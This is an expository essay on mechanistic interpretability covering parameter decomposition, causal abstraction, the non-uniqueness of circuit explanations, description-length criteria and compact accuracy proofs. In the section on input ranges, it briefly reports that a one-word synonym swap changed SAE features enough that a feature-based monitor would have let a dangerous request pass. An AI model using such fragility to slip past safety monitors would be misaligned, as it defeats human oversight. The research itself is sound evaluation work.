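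The first subcomponent also works with another subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make most of the layer's heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. A single subcomponent therefore contributes to two behaviours, each involving several heads.

Attention heads are poor components in this model, because one head does several jobs and one job takes several heads. This also weakens the evidence from counting shared heads, since two tasks could depend on the same head but use different subcomponents inside it. The colour experiment is less open to this objection, because adjusting a few heads had the effects that the name circuit predicted.

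Bushnaq and colleagues also compared circuits made of subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Their circuit for this prediction has 150 subcomponents, and 95 of them reappear at the same positions in the circuit for "his" after "The prince lost". The shared subcomponents include a path that responds to "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely, but not the path that carries the information that a princess is female. This is only modest evidence of reuse, since the two prompts differ by a single word.

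The size of such a circuit depends heavily on how we test it. If we remove everything outside the circuit at once, six subcomponents are enough. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and also work for "The lady lost". But if an adversary can choose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the circuit of 150. The six can promote "her" but can't suppress rival predictions from other parts of the model. Tigges and colleagues tested their circuits by corrupting everything outside them at once, so those circuits may omit parts for the same reason.

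### Agreement between runs and a manual edit

Different runs of VPD agree only moderately. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents, which match only if both directions do, the average was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way did better, at 0.61 and 0.81 for the two types tested. Bushnaq and colleagues are uncertain how much weight to give this, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

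Editing is a more practical test of whether a subcomponent has a role of its own. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of emoticons such as :) and changed the output of one of them so that the model would predict the "o" of a surprised face. The edit worked without further training. But a conventional method, which trains a small addition to the same matrix, changed the emoticons with fewer side effects when it had 947 examples. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but more on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately picked an easy case, in which a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

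They also describe their explanations as incomplete. Their graphs record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and they chose their penalties largely because these worked in practice.

### Narrower targets and larger models

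Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the subcomponents that matter for chosen inputs and leave everything else in a large remainder. (Sharkey also worked on VPD, so this is not independent evidence.) They applied this method to the same four-layer model with two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". Analysing both lines together gave 77 subcomponents. Of these, 32 also appeared in the separate analyses of both lines, 18 appeared only for numpy and 19 only for pandas. The model therefore seems to handle the two lines with some shared subcomponents and some that are specific to each line.

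Vigouroux and Sharkey also extracted 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language that describes how web pages look. On their own, these predicted CSS code much as the full model does, but they failed on other languages. Many of them are also active on other text, which is good evidence of reuse but makes deleting all 1,638 an impractical way to remove the model's knowledge of CSS. When Vigouroux and Sharkey instead deleted single subcomponents specific to CSS, predictions for CSS got worse and those for other languages stayed the same.

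In a twelve-layer model, swapping the directions that the members of each of two pairs of subcomponents write made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The decomposition was not trained to produce this result, so the swap is stronger evidence than accurate reconstruction that these subcomponents carry the two associations.

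Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit and that backup mechanisms remain a problem. If two mechanisms can each produce the right output, a decomposition may keep one and omit the other. Self-repair can therefore make the results of parameter decomposition misleading, as it can with single ablations.

The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method on one matrix from each of three models. They showed a language model four examples that activate one subcomponent and one that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

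| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

They also deleted the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature. With VPD, this was usually no more precise than deleting random subcomponents, while with their own method on Qwen-3-8B it was 6.7 times as precise.

Cao and colleagues developed a rival method, so their comparison may not show VPD at its best, especially on single matrices, since Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together. Cao and colleagues also leave out the requirement that any combination of removals preserve the output. Their subcomponents are easier to describe, but this doesn't establish that we can combine explanations of different inputs, which is the main purpose of the requirement.

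Qwen-3-8B has about 120 times as many weights as the largest language model that researchers have fully decomposed with VPD. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that the most capable models would require scaling the method several orders of magnitude beyond what it has reached. They also point out that researchers would lack the known correct answers that guide this work on toy models.

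## When several decompositions fit the same network

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers judge an explanation by whether it passes certain tests. These tests single out the right explanation only if the wrong ones fail. A method is *identifiable* if only one explanation of a given network and behaviour meets its criteria. In small networks, thousands of different explanations can pass the same tests, yet researchers often write as if their methods were identifiable, for example when they say they have found "the circuit" for a task.

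### Comparing an algorithm with a network

*Causal abstraction*, one of the stricter tests, compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simple algorithm. It extends the condition for a closed level by requiring the network and the algorithm to still agree after we change something inside them.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that we can check by hand. A network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two activations:

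h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

It answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |

The network always answers correctly. Our candidate algorithm copies a into a variable V₁ and b into a variable V₂, then answers "true" if both are 1. We suppose that h₁ corresponds to V₁ and h₂ to V₂.

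To test this, we use *interchange interventions*. We run the network on one input, the source, and record h₁. We then run it on another input, the base, but replace h₁ with the recorded value. We do the same to V₁ in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Suppose the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1). The network now has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.50, which sum to 0.95, so it outputs "false". In the algorithm, V₁ and V₂ are both 1, so it outputs "true". The explanation fails this test, although the network and the algorithm give the same output on every ordinary input.

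*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two answers agree. Each of the two variables has 16 pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps. Six fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. That is only slightly better than the 75% a network would score by always answering "false", because only eight of the swaps should give "true". The network gets two of those eight right. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a failed swap. The weights changed slightly, the answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, and the IIA rose to 100%.

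The score also depends on which swaps we try. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA is ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. In large networks, researchers can test only a sample of them.

A variable may also be spread over several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore defines IIA for swaps that rotate the activations, exchange some of the new coordinates and rotate back. Its method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that as many swaps as possible agree with the algorithm.

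Geiger and colleagues say that causal abstraction determines how a network actually produces its behaviour, rather than how it might. This would be true if only one algorithm, at one location in the network, could reach 100%.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether this is true in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

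They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the first, they looked for circuits before interpreting them. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a circuit so that each neuron's activations always matched its gate's output. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

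In the second strategy, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could carry its variables. They tested only two candidate algorithms, but each fitted the network in more than one place. In total, they found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, not counting mappings contained in larger ones.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks of different sizes on simple logic gates. The median number of explanations per network rose steeply with the number of neurons in each hidden layer:

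| Strategy | 2 neurons per layer | 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are lower limits because the researchers counted only circuits that left out about 30% or more of the network. These medians also exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

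Counts of explanations like these include both real rivals and explanations that don't meaningfully conflict. In another XOR network of the same size, four of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had perfect mappings. One is "at least one input is true, and not both are." Another is "it is not the case that both are true or neither is." These two fit the same neurons and differ only in where the negations go, so accepting both would hardly be contradictory. The other two formulas also assign a role to a neuron in the second hidden layer, so they make a different claim about the network.

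Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. The decline was significant up to four gates but not beyond. Language models perform many tasks with the same weights, so they may be less ambiguous than a network that learns only XOR. But they are also far wider, and in these experiments wider networks had more explanations. Nobody can tell from networks this small which effect is stronger in a large model.

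To get closer to realistic conditions, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They searched the last four layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly on the activations from the earlier layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

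This extends the result to real images and learned activations. But the researchers designed the narrow layers at the end, which are about as small as the XOR network. The test therefore shows that ambiguity in a small part survives when that part belongs to a larger network. We can't conclude from it how ambiguous the wide layers are, or whether transformers trained on text behave the same way. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

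### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues allowed only mappings onto groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any reversible transformation of a layer's activations before the swap, instead of only a rotation. They prove that we can then match any algorithm for a task to any network, on five assumptions:

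- We could list all the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can result from some pattern of activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for all the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

They think these assumptions are reasonable in practice, though the second and third can fail. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights if we ignore rounding.

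The proof works because a swap usually puts the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and an unrestricted transformation can treat each of these states as a special case. In the network of Geiger and colleagues, one failed swap left the activations at 0.45 and 0.50. A transformation could leave the four ordinary states unchanged but turn this pair into 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1 and so give the answer the algorithm requires. Repairing every other failed swap in the same way would bring the IIA to 100%, but the transformation would be performing the computation that we credit to the network. Such repairs are always possible because each input produces distinct activations and infinitely many activation patterns lead to each output.

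A proof that a transformation exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained transformations. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and the name task from the circuit studies. The algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough transformation, the IIA reached 100% even in models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so this result falls outside the theorem, which covers only networks that can.

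The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible transformation had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, both before and after that point, so its IIA could not show whether the model had learned the task. Similarly, many features of sparse autoencoders trained on random networks had good descriptions, so a good description does not by itself show that a network has learned anything.

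This result has two limits. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms never exceeded an IIA of about 50%, even with a flexible transformation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the transformation they trained. The matches they did find held for new sentences, but the IIA was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose at least some matches that depend on special cases.

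### Why a limit on the mapping is an assumption

The obvious remedy is to forbid complicated transformations. With only rotations allowed, the 410-million-weight model's IIA rose roughly in step with its task performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes produced an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

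If we allow only rotations, we also assume that each variable occupies its own set of perpendicular directions. If we require each variable to occupy its own neurons, we assume that neurons are the components. Either assumption may be right for a particular network, but a test that presupposes it cannot confirm it. In the pair-comparison network, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but stayed high in every layer with flexible transformations. A researcher who trusted the restriction to rotations would conclude that the variables were no longer there in usable form. The scores alone don't show whether the variables were there in a curved form that rotations cannot isolate or the flexible transformations reconstructed them.

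Sutter and colleagues note that the same dispute arose over probes. A complicated probe may learn to compute a concept the network never uses, while a simple one may miss a concept the network stores in a complicated way. They say this debate was never resolved and recommend choosing the restriction case by case. Someone with independent evidence that a feature is a direction can reasonably use rotations.

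Restricting the allowed mappings keeps the test from becoming trivial, but it doesn't make the explanation unique. Mappings onto neurons are more restricted than rotations, yet Méloux and colleagues still found 159 such mappings for two algorithms.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Whether this matters depends on how the surviving explanations differ. Suppose a network controls a light using the positions of two switches, A and B, where 0 is off and 1 is on. It computes s = A + B and t = max(0, s − 1), then turns the light on if s − 2t is greater than ½. The light is therefore on when exactly one switch is on.

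One explanation is that the network adds the positions and checks whether the total is close to 1. Another is that it checks whether the positions differ. Each explanation has a single internal variable, which we can match to the activations s and t together. If we replace both activations with those from another input, the network gives the answer for that input, and each explanation gives the same answer when we replace its variable in the same way. Both explanations therefore have an IIA of 100% on the four inputs.

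Now someone replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both halfway. The total is 1, so the first explanation predicts that the light is on. The positions are the same, so the second predicts that it is off. The network computes s = 1 and t = 0, and turns the light on.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to non-uniqueness, and this case shows how they differ. According to the pragmatic response, we don't need a unique explanation as long as the one we have lets us predict behaviour and change it. This is correct while the switches have only two positions, because either explanation then does both. With dimmers, the second explanation fails even this standard, but nobody would know that without trying the halfway setting or having some other reason to prefer the first. A company that wants assurances about inputs it has never tried can't treat explanations as interchangeable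 just because they have passed the same tests.

Another response is to adopt stricter criteria. The simplest is to choose the smallest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a quite different explanation because it has one more part. This criterion also doesn't help with the switches, since each explanation has one variable and they all take about equally long to state.

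A better criterion, from the theory of causal abstraction, is that an explanation should account for all of the network's states. In the switch network, s is 0 when both switches are off and 2 when both are on. The second explanation treats these states as the same and so doesn't explain why they differ, which counts in favour of the first. But a third explanation, that the network records whether none, one or both switches are on, also accounts for all three values of s, and it makes no prediction about dimmers. The criterion doesn't decide between the first and third explanations.

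We could also require, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, that the output stay correct no matter which unimportant parts remain. This stricter test would probably eliminate some of the 85 circuits, but it would not help us choose between two accounts of the same circuit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose judging explanations by a list of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They cite a real case in which Chughtai and colleagues, and then Stander and colleagues, gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. One of the virtues they consider most important is fruitfulness, which they define as how well an explanation predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it. By this standard, the first account of the light would be better as soon as someone tried the dimmers. Applying the standard requires researchers to look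 for inputs on which the surviving explanations disagree, which are more informative than further inputs on which they agree.

The last response is that equivalent formulations also coexist in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. This is a good defence of the two XOR formulas that differ only in their negations. It doesn't work for the two accounts of the light, because they make different predictions.

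The large counts from the XOR experiment therefore don't measure how serious the problem is. XOR has only four inputs, and every explanation that Méloux and colleagues accepted gives the right answer on all of them. The explanations can still make different predictions about what changing a particular neuron would do, which matters to someone who wants to edit the network. To find out how often valid explanations differ on unseen inputs, researchers would need a task with many more inputs. They could accept explanations using some of the inputs and compare the explanations' predictions on the rest.

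### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another approach tests whether two networks work in the same way without first deciding what that way is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the first network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the second network. If the networks work in the same way, there should be no systematic difference. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

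They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers that used the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore detected differences that accuracy did not.

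Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits, but that the circuits differ between the two families. The congruity scores match these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva hope researchers will be able to study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way.

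Such a comparison might also have been a warning about the dimmers. A second network could compute A − B and B − A, replace negative results with zero and add the two. It would control the light just as the first network does for all four switch settings, but turn it off when both dimmers were halfway. Its activations for A alone differ from those for B alone, whereas the first network's are the same in both cases, so no linear transformation of the first network's activations can reproduce them. A researcher could notice this difference without testing any halfway settings.

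However, Sun and Toneva's method also depends on a choice about how networks store information, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the method relies on circuits that other researchers had already found, since Sun and Toneva created the variants by altering parts outside those circuits. If a model has many valid circuits, as the XOR network did, a part outside one circuit may belong to another, and the score could depend on which circuit they started from.

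## What would justify treating a component as stable

If several explanations of a network can pass the same tests, independent reasons to expect a certain kind of structure become more valuable. Tasks that share parts provide one such reason. Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers does not, because training adjusts a complete network at every step.

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used an evolutionary algorithm to design small logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to report whether both X differs from Y and Z differs from W. Circuits that evolved towards this goal alone usually solved it with tangled wiring that didn't divide into parts. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon switched every 20 generations between this goal and a second one, which was to report whether at least one of the two pairs differs. These circuits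 developed one part that compared X with Y, another that compared Z with W, and a third that combined the results. Only the third part had to change after a switch, so the circuits adapted quickly. They lost this structure when the goal stopped changing.

Ordinary training resembles both conditions. A language model has a single goal throughout, predicting the next token. But different texts call for different combinations of the same skills, such as matching brackets and keeping track of names, so a part that serves many texts is useful. Ordinary training lacks the pressure to adapt quickly after each switch, and that pressure favoured separate parts in the experiment. The evidence from trained models is mixed too. GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same attention heads for two tasks, but in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, single jobs were spread over several heads.

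*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) offers a more general reason. It cites a theorem that deep networks of reasonable size can approximate any function built from a manageable number of simpler functions with only a few inputs each. Such functions include everything that a computer can calculate efficiently. This support is limited, because the theorem shows that a network with simple parts exists, not that training finds it. Cellular automata also consist of simple functions with three inputs each, and many of them still look random.

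Superposition has the opposite effect, because it lets mechanisms that are rarely active together share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an artificial example in which 64 small circuits, only one of them active at a time, fit into layers of 21 neurons. The circuits come in groups of eight that share neurons, and the sum of each group has the same mathematical form as a single circuit. Splitting a group into its circuits would not reduce the number of parts used per input, so a method that only minimises that number would report eight components where there are 64.

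We can measure how strongly features interact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from features. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer, the crosscoder retained 10% of its performance. These features are therefore much less independent than Simon's well-insulated rooms. But a crosscoder trained with a penalty on such interactions retained 63%, and the strongest feature's share could rise to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This suggests that much of the coupling came from the choice of features.

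### Six tests

None of this tells us whether a particular component exists. The table lists six tests that a claimed component should pass.

| Test | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its description predicts what happens when we change it, on a stated range of inputs | A mere correlation, like the barometer's with storms | Inputs outside the range, and rival descriptions that predict the same |
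| We can remove the parts called irrelevant in any combination | Hidden backups, and parts that matter but cancel out | Whether the component is really several parts that always work together |
| Repeating the analysis finds it again at the level claimed (direction, subspace or circuit) | An accident of the random starting point | Whether the network uses it |
| It keeps its role on tasks that nobody used to find it | A "Donkey Kong transistor" | Tasks that nobody has tried |
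| It predicts the result of an edit that nobody used to find it | A description adjusted to fit known results | Harder edits, and mechanisms that the edit didn't touch |
| Its description, plus corrections for its errors, is shorter than what it replaces | A lookup table with one entry per example | Whether people can understand it, and whether a shorter description exists |

A useless component can easily pass some of these tests. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine an SAE with large built-in offsets that keep the same harmless features active on every input. These features never change when someone rephrases a sentence, so they would look good to an auditor who checked only stability, even though they have nothing to do with what the model is computing.

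The level in the third test limits what we can do with the component. In the ship example, two analyses agreed only on a plane, so a researcher may replace everything in the plane with the values from another input, but has no good reason to remove "north-east" alone.

The fourth and fifth tests are related, but a component can pass either without the other. GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads keep their role in a second task, but knowing that role wasn't enough to predict that they would slightly hinder performance on that task. The numpy and pandas subcomponents that Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped passed a demanding version of the fifth test, but an association between two words is useful for only one narrow task.

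### What a stated range of inputs involves

Researchers normally check SAEs and transcoders on ordinary text, which leaves it unclear what range of inputs they are reliable on. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's SAEs, the overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) fell to 0.37 on average across layers, so about 11 of the 20 features stayed. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about five stayed. For the other SAEs and transcoders, which covered five model families, the overlap after one synonym was between 0.49 and 0.79. In one example, the leading features changed from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, and a monitor that relied on them would have let a dangerous request through.

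This may not be a flaw in the features. Dictionary synonyms don't always mean the same thing in context, and GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes. If the model processes the new sentence differently, a faithful description of the model's processing has to change too. We need to compare the description with the model, not with our opinion that two sentences mean the same thing.

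Ladner and Althoff do this by constructing a continuous set of activations around each sentence, meant to cover every combination of synonyms. They then prove an upper limit on how far the SAE's reconstruction can be from the real activations anywhere in that set. They also search for bad cases to get a lower limit, so the largest true error lies between the two. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically prove that no single activation is off by more than 1. But synonyms change the model's own activations by similar amounts, so an error of that size could hide the difference we want to see. Both limits rise in later layers, which means the large errors there are real and don't just reflect a weak proof.

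Retraining one SAE with these limits in mind reduced the proven error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 leading features, which they attribute to the fragility of GPT-2. Their guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because current software can't carry the set of activations through a whole language model.

### Counting the length of a description

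The sixth test uses the principle of *minimum description length* to check whether including a component shortens our overall description of the system. Suppose we want to send someone a set of data using as few bits as possible. We can send a rule, followed by any corrections it needs. A better rule shortens the corrections by more bits than it takes to state the rule.

Gauderis and colleagues apply this to explanations of networks. The data are what the network computes, the rule is the explanation, and the corrections are what the explanation gets wrong. Because we know the network exactly, they set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than adding the explanation's complexity to its error. They describe a network as a diagram of boxes containing functions, joined by wires. An explanation must assign each box a meaning that agrees with what the box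 does, and be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the function from it.

Their worked example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs, which gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each box or wire takes 16 bits and each weight takes 8.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box that does everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Two boxes for animals and one for colours, which also reads from the animal boxes | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
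| The same three boxes, without the connection between animals and colours | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits, 16 for the wire and 64 for the eight weights attached to it. It leaves the outputs unchanged only if those weights had no effect, so finding this shorter description also shows that colours don't depend on the animal part.

We can go further than the published example by multiplying the two animal boxes together, since everything is linear. This replaces their 136 weights with 64 and leaves two boxes, one for animals and one for colours, at a total of 1,136 bits. Description length can therefore favour merging parts as well as splitting them, and a decomposition that has a shorter description than the previous one may still be far from the shortest.

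The result also depends on the number of bits assigned to each box or wire. If each took 60 bits, the single box would take 2,228 bits and the second diagram 2,264, so the first step would no longer reduce the total. The constants therefore determine the direction of the change in this case, although Gauderis and colleagues say that the direction matters more than the constants.

A short description can still be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also count the bits needed to interpret the boxes, and derive what they call a parsimony criterion. Redrawing the diagram improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation. If redrawing saves 80 bits but yields parts that take 100 more bits to explain, it makes the explanation worse. Nobody knows how to measure this second number of bits, because it depends on the reader. They instead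 choose a code that gives short descriptions to structures people find easy to understand, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as people would, shortening the description always helps. This approach is based on the idea that what a capable network does is mostly understandable to people, which they present as a conjecture.

Starting from the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach nearly the same measure, though Ayonrinde also worked on the framework above. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this expression is the total description length with its sign reversed, so an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it shortens the total.

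The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, uses a version that measures surprise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* considers a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced either output, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit of explanation but reduces the total to 107.25, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time. Noticing a pattern in the NOT gates adds another 15 bits and reduces the total only to 107.17. Noticing a matching pattern in the AND and OR gates adds 7 more bits, but it completes the explanation and reduces the total to 23. Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them must be true.

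This example shows how trying to find components by shortening descriptions a little at a time can fail. The second observation supplied most of the answer, but by itself it barely shortened the description.

### Paying for accuracy in computation

This inquiry began with the view that the purpose of a component is to save computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure that saving directly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use what they know about a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then compare the length of the proof with how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

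Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no blocks of neurons, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were trained from different random seeds and had an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check every one.

The head attends more to larger numbers, whatever the last number in the list is, and then copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, and in most other cases the largest number gets much more. Copying works reliably for numbers above about 6, and only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers.

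Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks and the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
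| The same, without a correction for shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with attention reduced to its main direction | 4 million | 67.5% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Checking simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9 is enough to cover the input 5, 12, 40, 9. If the model outputs 40 with each distraction separately, it also outputs 40 with a mixture of them. This cuts the work by a factor of four million and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

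The third proof takes 16 times less computation again, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower. It finds the worst case for each piece of the computation separately, even when the pieces can't all be at their worst together. Suppose one piece contributes y to a total and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The true sum is always 0. But the lowest values of the two pieces, taken separately, are 0 and −10, as though y could be 0 in one place and 10 in the other. The correction in the table moves the shared variation into one of the pieces before looking for the worst case. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

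These results support using proofs as a measure of understanding. Someone who knew nothing about the mechanism would have to run every input. Proofs that used more of the mechanism also left fewer numbers to look up in the weights, about 16,000 for the second proof and 8,000 or fewer for those that needed less computation. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the description better. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a later study of networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, in which a more detailed explanation also gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof.

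But people had to work out the mechanism by hand for each of these proofs, even though the networks perform only very simple tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, to which Gross also contributed, outlines how one might generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder. The resulting error bounds are informative for a single layer but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

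### How small errors add up

Errors in describing components accumulate. If an explanation divides a computation into fifty successive parts and describes each to within 2%, the final result could be too high by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, if every part is 2% too high. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.02 × √50, or 14%. The 2% bound on each part is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the size of the final error.

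Gauderis and colleagues require the description of each component to be accurate within a tolerance, and say that meeting this requirement necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if the tolerance is zero, but otherwise we also need to know how the components' errors combine.

A proof must cover the worst case unless that case can be ruled out. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the product introduces only a small error. But if we simplify each table before multiplying, the worst-case combined error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, because the errors have no structure to describe.

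In a deep network, each layer can also magnify the errors it receives. The crosscoder proof allows for this by multiplying the error from the previous layer by K, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any difference, and then adding the layer's own error. Suppose each layer adds 0.02. After ten layers, the bound on the total error is 0.2 if K is 1 and about 20 if K is 2. If K is ½, the bound never exceeds 0.04, however many layers there are. Engineers design digital circuits to behave like this last case, with each block restoring its signal before passing it on. For anyone who wants to combine descriptions of a trained network's components, whether the components restore their signals matters at least as much as whether each description is accurate.

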